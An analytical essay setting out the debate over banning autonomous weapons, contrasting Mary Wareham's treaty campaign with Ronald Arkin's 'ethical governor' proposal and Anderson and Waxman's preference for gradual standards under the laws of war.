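# Mary Wareham's disagreements with skeptics of a killer robots ban

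## What Wareham asks for and who disagrees

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its founding in 2012 until March 2021. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. Many who take these weapons seriously oppose a treaty ban, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, and several governments that consider the existing laws of war sufficient.

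### A career in weapons treaties

Wareham had already worked on two successful bans. According to an older copy of her Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Mary Wareham*, she helped Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1996 and 1997. States concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and Williams and the campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. From 1998 to 2006 Wareham worked at Human Rights Watch, where she set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the treaty. She then spent two years at Oxfam New Zealand and contributed to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

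Landmines still shape how Wareham argues. In SafeGround's *Stay in Command* (2020), a podcast interview with a small Australian disarmament group, she recalled that mines had killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people before states banned them, and said autonomous weapons offered a chance to act first. She also sees the two problems as continuous. In her view, an armed group that wires an infrared sensor to an explosive has built an anti-personnel mine, so the mine treaty has already dealt with what she called the "dumb end" of the concern. *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (Anderson 2016) excludes mines from the category because a mine only reacts to a footfall and does not actively target anything. On that view the mine ban is a rather distant precedent, whereas Wareham treats it as a close one.

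The campaign began in October 2012, when Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. In *Passing the Baton*, her farewell as coordinator, Wareham recalls that pundits immediately derided the name and called the goal futile. A month after the meeting, Human Rights Watch published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*. According to Common Dreams (2012), the report warned that killer robots would lack the human qualities that check the killing of civilians and would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. By the time Wareham stepped down, the coalition had 172 member organizations in 62 countries.

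She stayed on at Human Rights Watch and became deputy director of its Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division in 2024. The organization now lists her as a former deputy director. It advertised the job with a closing date of 2 November 2025, and Verity Coyle, previously of Amnesty International, holds it today.

### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

The founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and a legal principle of human control over the use of force. Wareham repeated this demand for years with little variation. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which she delivered in Geneva, she asked states to ban weapons that "once activated, would select and attack targets without human intervention". In an article that year, Wareham (2018) wanted the ban to cover development,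 production and use.

She also told the Geneva delegates that codes of conduct and political declarations (public commitments by states that have no legal force) were not enough, and that only a ban treaty would be. A year earlier, when many states were pledging never to acquire such weapons, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) had argued that such policies were inadequate because they can expire and later governments can override or replace them.

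Much of the disagreement depended on what counted as "fully" autonomous. The campaign told states in 2017 that it did not want to prohibit autonomous systems in general, civilian or military, and Wareham said in 2020 that it had been careful to target future weapons, not existing ones. Anderson questioned where the line between them falls. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the systems that protect American warships from missiles already pick and engage targets faster than a person can react. A human supervisor can in principle override them, but Anderson thinks that role is partly nominal and argues that some of these systems are, in practical terms, already fully autonomous. Nobody seriously disputes that they are lawful in the settings they were built for. Anderson concludes that anyone who wants to ban the whole category carries a heavy burden.

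By November 2021, eight months after Wareham's departure, the campaign was asking for something with more parts. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policy makers, called for prohibitions on some systems and regulation of the others. The present version, in Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, runs as follows:

- A treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, such as those whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or whose mission could change midway without human approval. The campaign sometimes still calls these "fully autonomous weapons".
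- It should prohibit autonomous weapons that would target people, even when a human controls them.
- It should regulate every other autonomous weapon, so that people keep meaningful control over its use.

The treaty's scope is wide. Stop Killer Robots' *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) includes every system that, after a person activates it, uses sensor processing to determine the specific target and the exact time and place of attack.

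This answers Anderson's point about existing weapons fairly well. Iron Dome fires at rockets and defends a known area, so it would presumably fall under the regulations and stay legal. The campaign no longer needs a definition of "fully autonomous" that excludes every accepted weapon. This also disposes of the complaint that campaigners want to outlaw autonomy itself, which was never quite fair to them.

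Other objections remain, and one gets stronger. Anderson's moral objection to a ban is that it would give up technology that might, if it works, spare both civilians and soldiers. The ban on targeting people is open to that objection because it would apply to an accurate weapon under close human control as well as to a clumsy one. The campaign accepts this but argues that a machine that processes people through sensors treats them as objects. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in a 2025 report, covered by Common Dreams, that the affront to dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors. Someone who judges weapons by their effects will not find that persuasive, and redrafting the treaty does not resolve the disagreement. The new formula also fails to satisfy governments that see no need for new law. They may like it less than the old one because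 it would put new rules on weapons they already own.

Other states have probably found it easier to support a mix of prohibitions and regulations than a ban. Wareham counted 22 countries in favor of a ban treaty in early 2018 and 30 in September 2020, while the 2025 report put support for negotiating an instrument "to prohibit and regulate" at 129 or more. Because the 2025 figure covers a different proposal, it doesn't show how many more states came to support a ban.

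### Meaningful human control

Both the prohibitions and the regulations depend on the phrase "meaningful human control", coined by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. Wareham prefers "control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because she thinks those words imply a weaker role for the person. (The Pentagon's standard is appropriate levels of human judgment.) "Meaningful" is meant to rule out a token operator. In the 2020 interview she divided the idea into three components, which can be illustrated with a loitering munition.

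A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy hunts for radar signals, so a commander might launch one against an enemy air-defense radar. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its guidance for autonomous weapons, described the Harpy in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) and said he knew of no one using its fully autonomous mode in combat.

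Under the **decision-making** component, Wareham requires an operator to understand the surroundings, how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and to have enough time to deliberate. A commander using the Harpy would need to know that it responds to radar signals, which other radars are running nearby, and who is likely to be near them. The Harpy does not look for people, but as Scharre pointed out, a person standing beside a radar it attacks will probably die.

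The **technological** component concerns what the makers build into the weapon, which should behave predictably and reliably, pass relevant information back to the operator, and let the operator step in after launch. Scharre understood the original Harpy to be wholly autonomous, which would count against it, whereas its successor, the Harop, has a mode that keeps a human in the decision. He could not establish whether the Harop can also attack on its own, and the manufacturer was not forthcoming when he asked. This is awkward for any treaty, because one munition could be legal and another that looks like it illegal, depending on a setting that no outsider can see.

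The **operational** component limits when and where the weapon may operate, for how long, and against what. Scharre's example of a missile that hunts tanks applies here. If the missile can search a one-kilometer area for one minute, the person who fired it has in effect chosen the target, but if it can search over 1,000 kilometers for eight hours, the missile chooses the target. He saw no obvious place to draw the line between these cases, because the right limit for tanks in a city differs from the right limit for ships on the open sea. Wareham did not propose a line either, and said the acceptable level of control "requires a negotiation".

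The campaign's ban on targeting people would not apply to the Harpy, so the weapon's legality under the treaty would depend entirely on whether the commander can limit its search. If the same airframe carried a sensor that looks for human bodies, the treaty would prohibit it, however tight those limits were.

### The rules already in force, and how Geneva decides

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, already binds anyone who launches such a weapon. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a radar in an empty field would break neither rule, but destroying the same radar on a hospital roof might be unlawful even though the radar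 is a military object. Before a state fields a new weapon, it is also supposed to carry out a *weapons review* to check that the weapon can be used lawfully. Anderson stresses that reviewers assess a system for particular uses and environments, so a weapon may be approved for use on the open ocean but not in a city.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle cues. Scharre agrees in part, saying that radars are easier to identify than fighters who wear no uniform. Wareham's objection is more basic. She says the laws of war "were written for humans, not for machines", and that machines are not going to interpret them.

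States have discussed killer robots in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which its members can add protocols on particular weapons. Wareham's favorite precedent is the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers that permanently blind people, which members agreed before any army had deployed them and which left other military lasers legal. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. When the five-yearly review conference of 2021 failed to agree on steps toward new law, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. Foulkes (2026) reported in *Killer robots* that the review conference of November 2026 also ended without binding rules.

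Wareham said in 2020 that when a review conference fails, it is often time to leave and find another way. States could work through the UN General Assembly or negotiate on their own, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. She favored adopting a text within 18 months of the start of negotiations, and thought a clear treaty with committed members mattered more than a large membership. She did want the United States, Russia and China to join, and admitted that it was hard to make the case for going ahead without them.

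### Three disputes, and how directly the parties argued

Arkin disagrees with the campaign about what machines can do. He thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, with the help of an "ethical governor", software that withholds lethal force unless coded legal rules permit it. Anderson and Waxman would have states develop standards gradually instead of adopting a ban. Governments such as Britain's see no need for a new treaty because they find no gap in existing law.

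Only the governments argued with Wareham in person. She recalled a 2013 meeting where campaigners questioned American officials about the Pentagon's new directive on autonomy. The officials replied that people in the Pentagon held differing views, and that the policy had followed months of argument among soldiers back from Afghanistan, military lawyers and procurement officials. Wareham repeatedly addressed delegates in Geneva. By August 2019, according to Common Dreams (2019), campaigners were publicly accusing the United States of helping to block a treaty.

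Wareham had less contact with the academics. The first footnote of Anderson's 2016 article cites a statement she made at the United Nations on 16 October 2015, but only as an example of advocacy for a ban. Anderson then rejects the campaign's position without discussing her statement. The 2018 podcast was a series of separate interviews, not a debate. Wareham appeared with Bonnie Docherty, a colleague at Human Rights Watch who also teaches at Harvard Law School. Peter Asaro, an ethicist and member of the campaign, spoke on his own, as did Scharre, who had the most to say about why a ban might fail.

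Wareham seems to have had little interest in this sort of exchange. In 2020 she listed some standard objections, that nobody could verify a ban and that no big country would sign one, and said she would rather work with people who were taking action. Docherty and others wrote most of the detailed legal replies. Wareham discussed the idea of a law-abiding robot only briefly, saying that "a couple of roboticists" had argued in the early days for programming the laws of war into a machine. She didn't name them, but the description fits Arkin. She doubted that anyone still thought this was possible, and expected that even if it were, stupid autonomous weapons would arrive before smart ones.

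## Arkin's claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says he is against killing in all its forms and hopes nobody ever needs an autonomous weapon. He defends research on them because of how people behave in war. He made the case briefly in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* (2015), a pair of opposing essays that he and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch wrote for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. His argument runs roughly like this:

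1. Wars will continue, and soldiers will go on killing civilians through error, carelessness and crime.
2. Much of this comes from combat itself, which puts people under stress that they were never built for, at a pace they can't handle.
3. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger, and it may eventually have better sensors than a person and combine information faster.
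4. Robots could therefore come to make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, at least on narrow missions.
5. If that is possible, a ban would throw away a way of saving civilians.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* states that 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Forty-seven percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines said noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade, and fewer than half would report a teammate for unethical behavior.

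The survey's results are disturbing, but they don't show what share of attacks were unlawful, so they don't provide the human error rate that Arkin needs to compare with a robot's. The 10 percent figure combines damaged property with mistreated people, and most of the other answers concern attitudes.

Arkin also cites "scenario fulfillment", the habit of reading new information as confirmation of what one already expects. It contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Killer Robots and the Future of War* (2020), an episode of the podcast Brave New Planet that features Arkin as its expert on robot ethics, opens with a case in which an officer's expectations helped him judge correctly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer report five incoming American missiles. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he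 told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Arkin's view is more cautious than many summaries of it. In 2008, the year before he published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he called the idea that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers "my research hypothesis". He doesn't expect the robots to be perfect. He wants a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until researchers know whether the weapons can reduce civilian deaths, and says he would accept a ban if they can't. He would confine the robots to missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone, and keep them out of counterinsurgencies. They would work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them.

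Arkin's plan suits guarding a perimeter better than clearing rooms, because the people behind a door may be a family. A robot on any of these missions would probably target people, which the campaign would now prohibit even under close human control. So even with his restrictions, Arkin is further from the campaign's position than he first seems.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of the ethical governor with Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and can block or modify a lethal action.

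The governor needs the robot's proposed action, its sensor data, any available outside intelligence and the rules that apply. For each possible target, the sensors must supply a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. Mission planners set the minimum certainty in advance.

The rules are either prohibitions, which encode the laws of war and the limits of the particular mission, or obligations, which encode orders, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. One prohibition in the prototype applies if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Changing the coded laws of war requires special "two-key" permission.

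Suppose that λ is the robot's certainty about a target, τ is the minimum certainty, *F* is the set of active prohibitions and *O* the set of active obligations. A proposed attack *a* passes only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau, \qquad \forall f \in F:\ \neg f(a), \qquad \exists o \in O:\ o(a).$$

The robot may fire only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation does. Someone must also have authorized lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. The robot therefore leaves a lawful target alone unless its orders require an attack. This is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has a duty to make.

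An attack that passes this test goes to a second stage, where the software picks the most effective weapon and searches for positions to release it from. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings from each remaining one. It then checks the least harmful option against a table that ranks the target's military importance from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, a little at level 2, and even a high amount at level 5. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon meets the limit, the robot doesn't fire.

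Proportionality requires more than a search for the least harmful way to hit a convoy, which a computer can do. Somebody also has to decide how many civilian deaths hitting the convoy would justify. The governor's table records that decision. Arkin's team filled the table with hypothetical values, and an army would have to supply real ones. A human would still make the judgment, but about targets in general and before knowing anything about the particular attack.

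### What the simulations took for granted

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose other software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The drone had orders to attack convoys, and the target was important enough to allow limited collateral damage. The governor rejected a bomb release that would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings and allowed it, although the people in the taxi might die.

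These demonstrations showed that software can apply some rules of war consistently once it has the facts. The drone already had the hospital's location and had correctly identified the enemy. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. They believed it would eventually be possible in real combat, but the simulations didn't test it.

In a harder hypothetical case, a robot guarding a perimeter has wounded an armed man. He lies on the ground with his rifle within reach and raises one arm. The robot is 95 percent certain that he is a combatant, above the required minimum of 90 percent, and it has orders to engage armed intruders.

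If the sensors also detect that the man is wounded or surrendering, the governor changes his status to noncombatant, blocks the shot and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. A frightened soldier might have fired. But if the sensors misclassify the raised arm as a reach for the rifle, an obligation applies and no prohibition does. With no civilians nearby, the governor lets the robot shoot, and the robot kills a man who was surrendering even though all of the governor's rules worked as intended.

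Arkin's strongest point is that a robot can take the risk of waiting. If it had to be at least 99 percent certain of a target before firing, it would hold fire below that threshold and could try to get a better look. But an army that sets the threshold that high will also let some real attackers through, and its commanders may well lower it when they are losing a battle.

In *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a 2015 debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one contributor disputed claims like Arkin's by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that "combatant" is "not a visual category". People without uniforms become lawful targets because of what they are doing, which a camera may not reveal. Arkin compares autonomous weapons to precision-guided bombs because Human Rights Watch had favored such bombs in cities, but the same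 contributor rejected the comparison. A guided bomb accurately hits a place that a person has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon must also choose the target correctly.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studied autonomy at Duke University, gave Brave New Planet an example that supports Arkin's claim. If a child walks out of a building half a second before a missile arrives, a human operator can't react in time, but a weapon with good enough perception might steer away. But she also said nobody knew how to certify autonomous systems, because even a change in the sun's angle can alter what they perceive. She opposed a ban but wanted such weapons tested before anyone fielded them.

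AI has improved greatly since then. Software now routinely applies written rules to described situations, and in that respect Arkin's forecast looks better than it did in 2009 or 2020. But his prototype could already apply rules to facts. The doubt was always whether a machine could get the facts right in the middle of a war, against an enemy trying to deceive its sensors, and progress elsewhere is only indirect evidence about that. Settling the matter would require comparing the rates of unlawful attacks by machines and soldiers in similar conditions. Neither Arkin nor the campaign has offered such a comparison, so both his claim about conduct in war and the claim that machines will never manage it remain unproven.

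The two sides also want the evidence to show different things. In recent Common Dreams coverage, a critic of American policy called for guardrails that "guarantee a distinction between civilians and combatants". Arkin claims only that robots could do better than soldiers, who can't guarantee that distinction either.

### Wareham's reply

In a brief answer to SafeGround in 2020, Wareham said that machines would not interpret the laws of war, that nobody thought roboticists could program those laws into them, and that "stupid" weapons would in any case arrive before the "super smart ones". She added that she had heard promises of accuracy and reliability throughout her career, and that the technology was unproven.

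Wareham is right that Arkin's "ethical governor" doesn't interpret the law. Lawyers and programmers would do that beforehand, and the machine would apply their interpretation. This may be good enough for a rule against bombing hospitals, provided the map is up to date. It works much less well for proportionality, which depends on circumstances the programmers may not have foreseen. Her objection is a reason not to leave all legal decisions to machines, but it doesn't show that every coded rule would fail.

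Wareham was wrong about expert opinion. Eight weeks later, Brave New Planet released its episode with Arkin, who still believed that robots could reduce civilian casualties by following coded limits in narrow situations. He gave the example of marking schools, hospitals and places of worship on a map and using GPS to stop anyone from firing there. This is much narrower than programming all the laws of war, so Wareham may have meant a more ambitious claim.

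Wareham's best argument is her prediction about stupid weapons, which could be true even if Arkin is right about everything else. A weapon that fires at whatever moves is far easier to build than one that recognizes surrender. Paulo Santos, a scientist who took part in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, estimated that any laboratory for intelligent robotics could build a crude version within weeks. It couldn't climb stairs, but it would be an autonomous weapon. An army in a hurry has good reason to buy the cheap version and add the governor later or not at all.

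Arkin can reply that this is why he wants a moratorium, but a moratorium, like a treaty, restrains only those who observe it. Santos's conclusion was the opposite of Wareham's. He had signed an open letter calling for a ban, but thought that a ban couldn't stop something so easy to build and would push the work into secret laboratories, so he preferred strict regulation. Wareham's prediction is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't establish that a ban is the right action.

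### Goose and Arkin in 2015

The essays by Arkin and Goose in *Communications of the ACM* are the nearest thing to a direct exchange between Arkin and Human Rights Watch, where Goose directed the Arms Division, although neither man mentions the other. Goose had made much the same argument to AI researchers that January, in remarks he published as *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Arkin had also been a guest on the same WHYY radio program as the campaign's Peter Asaro earlier that year.

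Goose conceded that nobody could prove whether technology would ever solve the problem, but he thought the burden of proof should fall on those who want the weapons. Arkin considered the existing level of civilian deaths unacceptable and argued that stopping the research would have victims too. Still, his moratorium would give Goose much of what he wanted, because it would keep the weapons off the battlefield until someone had shown that they help.

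Arkin and Goose differ most clearly over what happens if the research succeeds. Arkin would then introduce the robots gradually, under rules about where and how to use them. Goose expected such rules to fail, because a country that already owned the weapons would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle. Arkin doesn't really answer this objection in his essay. A commander's desperation doesn't make a robot approved for guarding an empty perimeter safe to use in a town.

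Goose also wanted to ban research that was explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or had no other use, though he didn't want to stop work on AI or military robots in general. The ethical governor was designed for such a weapon, so the ban could end the project meant to test Arkin's claim. Part of the work might continue, because Arkin suggested that similar software could advise soldiers and leave the decision to them, which Goose's rule would seem to allow.

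### Fewer errors, more attacks

Even if Arkin succeeds in lowering the share of attacks that are wrongful, robots could kill more civilians than soldiers do if they attack more often. If soldiers make 100 attacks and 10 percent are wrongful, that is 10 wrongful attacks. If robots halve the rate to 5 percent but make 300 attacks, there are 15. If each wrongful attack kills the same number of civilians, halving the rate saves lives only if the number of attacks less than doubles.

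These figures are invented, but armies might well attack more often. Goose argued that leaders would go to war more readily if they had fewer soldiers' lives to lose. Paul Scharre told Brave New Planet about Richard Gatling, who invented an early rapid-fire gun during the American Civil War. Gatling hoped it would save soldiers' lives, since four men with the gun could do the work of a hundred and armies would need fewer men. But the gun's successors helped kill millions in the First World War.

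Arkin's plan to keep robots alongside soldiers might limit the increase, but the governor can't, because it checks individual attacks, not the decision to go to war. It also doesn't address a danger that, according to Wareham, roboticists described to the campaign in its early days: the autonomous weapons of two opposing armies could react to each other and escalate before anyone can stop them. This could happen even if each weapon passed its own tests.

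### The objection that better machines would not answer

Better sensors and software could in principle deal with mistaken identity, missed surrenders and bad estimates of civilian harm, but they would not satisfy people who think it is wrong for a machine to make the decision at all. Goose called this moral objection perhaps the most powerful one to the weapons. Bonnie Docherty argued that algorithms would turn human lives into numerical values, Symons reports in *Banning killer robots*. She applied this to soldiers as well as civilians, so in her view even a lawful attack would violate the target's dignity.

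Wareham takes this view too. She told Brave New Planet that the campaign wanted to stigmatize the weapons so that everyone would understand that "even if you could do it, it's not right and you shouldn't". This is a better reply to Arkin than her doubts about programming, because it would hold however much robots improved.

Arkin weighs the objection about dignity against the deaths of innocent people. His 2015 essay doesn't discuss dignity by name, but on the podcast he challenged anyone who rejects his solution to say what they would do about the innocent people being slaughtered now. Wareham didn't respond because the producers interviewed them separately. One possible response is Arkin's own idea of software that advises soldiers, which would keep a person in charge and might still prevent some mistakes. But it would lose some of the benefit he hopes for, since that person could still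 be angry or afraid.

Defenders of the dignity argument also have to explain what is dignified about humans choosing whom to kill. Santos pointed out that humans chose the targets at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the people there were hardly treated as individuals. Someone who holds the dignity view can agree that those bombings were terrible and still think that delegating the choice to a machine adds another wrong. But if robots killed far fewer civilians, that person would have to accept extra deaths to avoid that wrong. Arkin would not accept them, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle their disagreement.

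Scharre's experience as an Army ranger illustrates the campaign's side of the argument. His sniper team was hiding near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came to look at them. They later realized she was probably reporting their position by radio, and fighters arrived soon afterward. Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting, and that a robot programmed to follow those laws perfectly would have shot her.

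Arkin's governor might not have shot the girl, since it also requires an obligation to attack. But an order to engage enemy scouts would have created that obligation, and then the girl's life would have depended on whether someone had thought to add a rule about children. When Scharre's team later discussed what to do in such a situation, no one brought up shooting her.

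## Anderson and Waxman's case for gradual standards instead of a ban

Kenneth Anderson teaches law at American University and Matthew Waxman at Columbia. Waxman has also held senior posts at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Their case against a ban depends more on the limits of treaties than on the capabilities of robots, and it predates the campaign. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) called prohibitory treaties unworkable in April of that year, seven months before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*.

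Anderson and Waxman criticized Human Rights Watch's report on autonomous weapons within a week of its release. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a law-blog post on the report and their critique, said a call for a ban could hardly be more sweeping. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic rebutted 12 claims by critics in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), and Human Rights Watch rebutted 16 in *Making the Case* (2016). Both publications quote Anderson and Waxman repeatedly. Bonnie Docherty was the lead writer of *Making the Case*, and Wareham was one of its editors.

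### Where to draw the line

Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a town with snipers. At first it spots an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. The next model attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. A later one attacks on its own and asks permission only if it expects too much harm to civilians. The enemy then learns to jam the radio link, so the engineers make the robot work without it, and the peacekeepers end up with a killer robot that nobody ever decided to build.

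Anderson and Waxman accept that "fully autonomous" is easy to define in the abstract. But applying the definition means judging whether the operator plays a large enough role, which depends on training and available time as well as on the machine. If a soldier has half a second to veto an attack, the weapon is effectively autonomous. They conclude that states will never agree on what a treaty prohibits.

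The campaign responds by asking how much control a person has, whatever the degree of automation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work*, which Wareham delivered in Geneva in 2019, proposes a treaty covering weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The treaty would not cover the first patrol robot, but it would cover the second if the person could not use the veto in practice. Human Rights Watch adds that negotiators usually settle definitions last. States began the cluster munitions talks in 2007 by promising to ban those "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and worked out which ones these were only in the final negotiations.

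In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) reply that the phrase "meaningful human control" only hides the disagreement. The United States could say its weapons already have such control, campaigners could say no autonomous weapon ever will, and other governments could endorse the phrase while secretly building whatever weapons they like.

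Anderson and Waxman are right that "human control" is vague, but so is much of the law they want to rely on. Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and they admit that nobody has a formula for it. A bigger difficulty is that proportionality applies to a particular attack, while a ban on production must apply to a type of weapon. The same robot might be under control when one alert soldier supervises it, but not when a tired soldier supervises twenty. Human control therefore works better as a rule about use than about what factories may build. The campaign's current proposal addresses this better than its old call for a ban did, since it would prohibit designs that nobody can control and regulate the use of the rest.

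### Who would join and who would cheat

The professors' second premise is that a ban would least affect the states most likely to build and use the weapons. Some governments would want the United States to press ahead because they expect its adversaries to have fewer scruples. Others might sign a ban and then break it, which is easier when the underlying technology has civilian uses. In The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, they added that violators would gain an advantage if compliant states had given up even research into autonomous defenses. Human Rights Watch says the ban on development would be narrower, though it would still cover work explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons, including defensive ones.

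In a 2019 statement, Wareham gave nine reasons for a treaty, several of them about compliance. She argued that a flat prohibition would be easier to enforce than rules applied case by case, that members could make violations a crime under national law, and that states that stayed out would still feel the stigma. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also pointed out that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties had called those bans impossible too, yet 107 states adopted the cluster munition treaty in 2008.

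Anderson and Waxman, by contrast, argue that early bans on submarines and military aircraft eroded once the weapons proved useful, while the ban on poison gas mostly held. They call the landmine ban quite successful but "very much the exception rather than the rule".

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, Wareham's favorite precedent, was pre-emptive like the one she wanted, but it was easy for armies to accept. According to Anderson and Waxman, the Pentagon's own lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s, and armies kept their other lasers. An army that gave up autonomy, however, could lose to a faster opponent.

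Landmines and cluster munitions are a harder test because armies had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. This fits Anderson and Waxman's view that states abandon a ban when they feel threatened. Still, the five left openly through the treaty's withdrawal procedure, which is better than secretly violating it.

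Cheating would also be harder to detect with autonomous weapons. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse or photograph an unexploded bomblet. But a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a person steered, and the proof would be in software and logs that the owner controls.

One rule in the mine treaty does help the campaign. The treaty allows a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls, when a soldier detonates it, but prohibits the mine when a tripwire sets it off. So at least one treaty already makes a weapon's legality depend on whether a human triggers it, though an inspector can check for a tripwire by looking.

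Anderson and Waxman also rely on reputation. They hope shared standards will make selling or using unlawful weapons more politically damaging, which is close to what Wareham means by stigma. A ban probably creates more stigma than a technical standard, because the public can understand a ban. Neither will do much to restrain a government that doesn't mind being condemned.

### What a ban might give up

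Their third premise, which is close to Arkin's, is that autonomous weapons might someday spare civilians and a ban would prevent anyone from finding out. Future generations wouldn't know what they had missed. Anderson and Waxman expect attitudes to change as people come to trust driverless cars and surgical robots, and think people may then find it immoral not to use the safer machine in war.

Human Rights Watch replies that weapons with a human in charge can provide many of the same benefits. Armed drones already keep their operators far from the battlefield and can use the same precise sensors. One of the professors' own examples supports this. They argue in their 2017 chapter that speed can protect civilians, because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. They cite NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, where crewed aircraft were too slow to attack moving vehicles accurately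 in a city. NATO responded by asking for American drones, and human operators fired the drones' weapons.

Human Rights Watch also invokes the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies the principle to environmental harm, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. This argument is weaker because Anderson and Waxman fear a different uncertain harm, the deaths that better weapons might have prevented, and the principle gives no way to decide which harm should take priority. The campaign therefore needs its moral objection as well.

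### Arms races and easier wars

Campaigners also say that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race. Human Rights Watch expects states to field poorly tested systems for fear of falling behind. It also warns that a malfunction in a swarm could trigger a massive attack and then a response in kind. Wareham told delegates in 2019 that a treaty should cover development and production as well as use, to stop the work "before it goes too far".

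Anderson and Waxman answer that American restraint would not prevent an arms race, because other countries are working on the same technology and much of it is civilian. This is a good reply to someone who wants the United States to give up the weapons unilaterally. Wareham wants a treaty that binds its rivals too, so Anderson and Waxman have to rely on their claim that the rivals won't join or comply.

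Anderson and Waxman also describe something very like an arms race. They expect a country, perhaps China or Russia, to sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting and ignores nearby civilians. The United States would consider it unlawful and refuse to copy it, but would need faster and more autonomous defenses against it. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they write, while a lawful weapon for the hardest environments is difficult to build. Wareham also predicted that stupid weapons would come before smart ones, but she took this as a reason for a treaty, while Anderson and Waxman concluded that responsible states should keep developing the technology.

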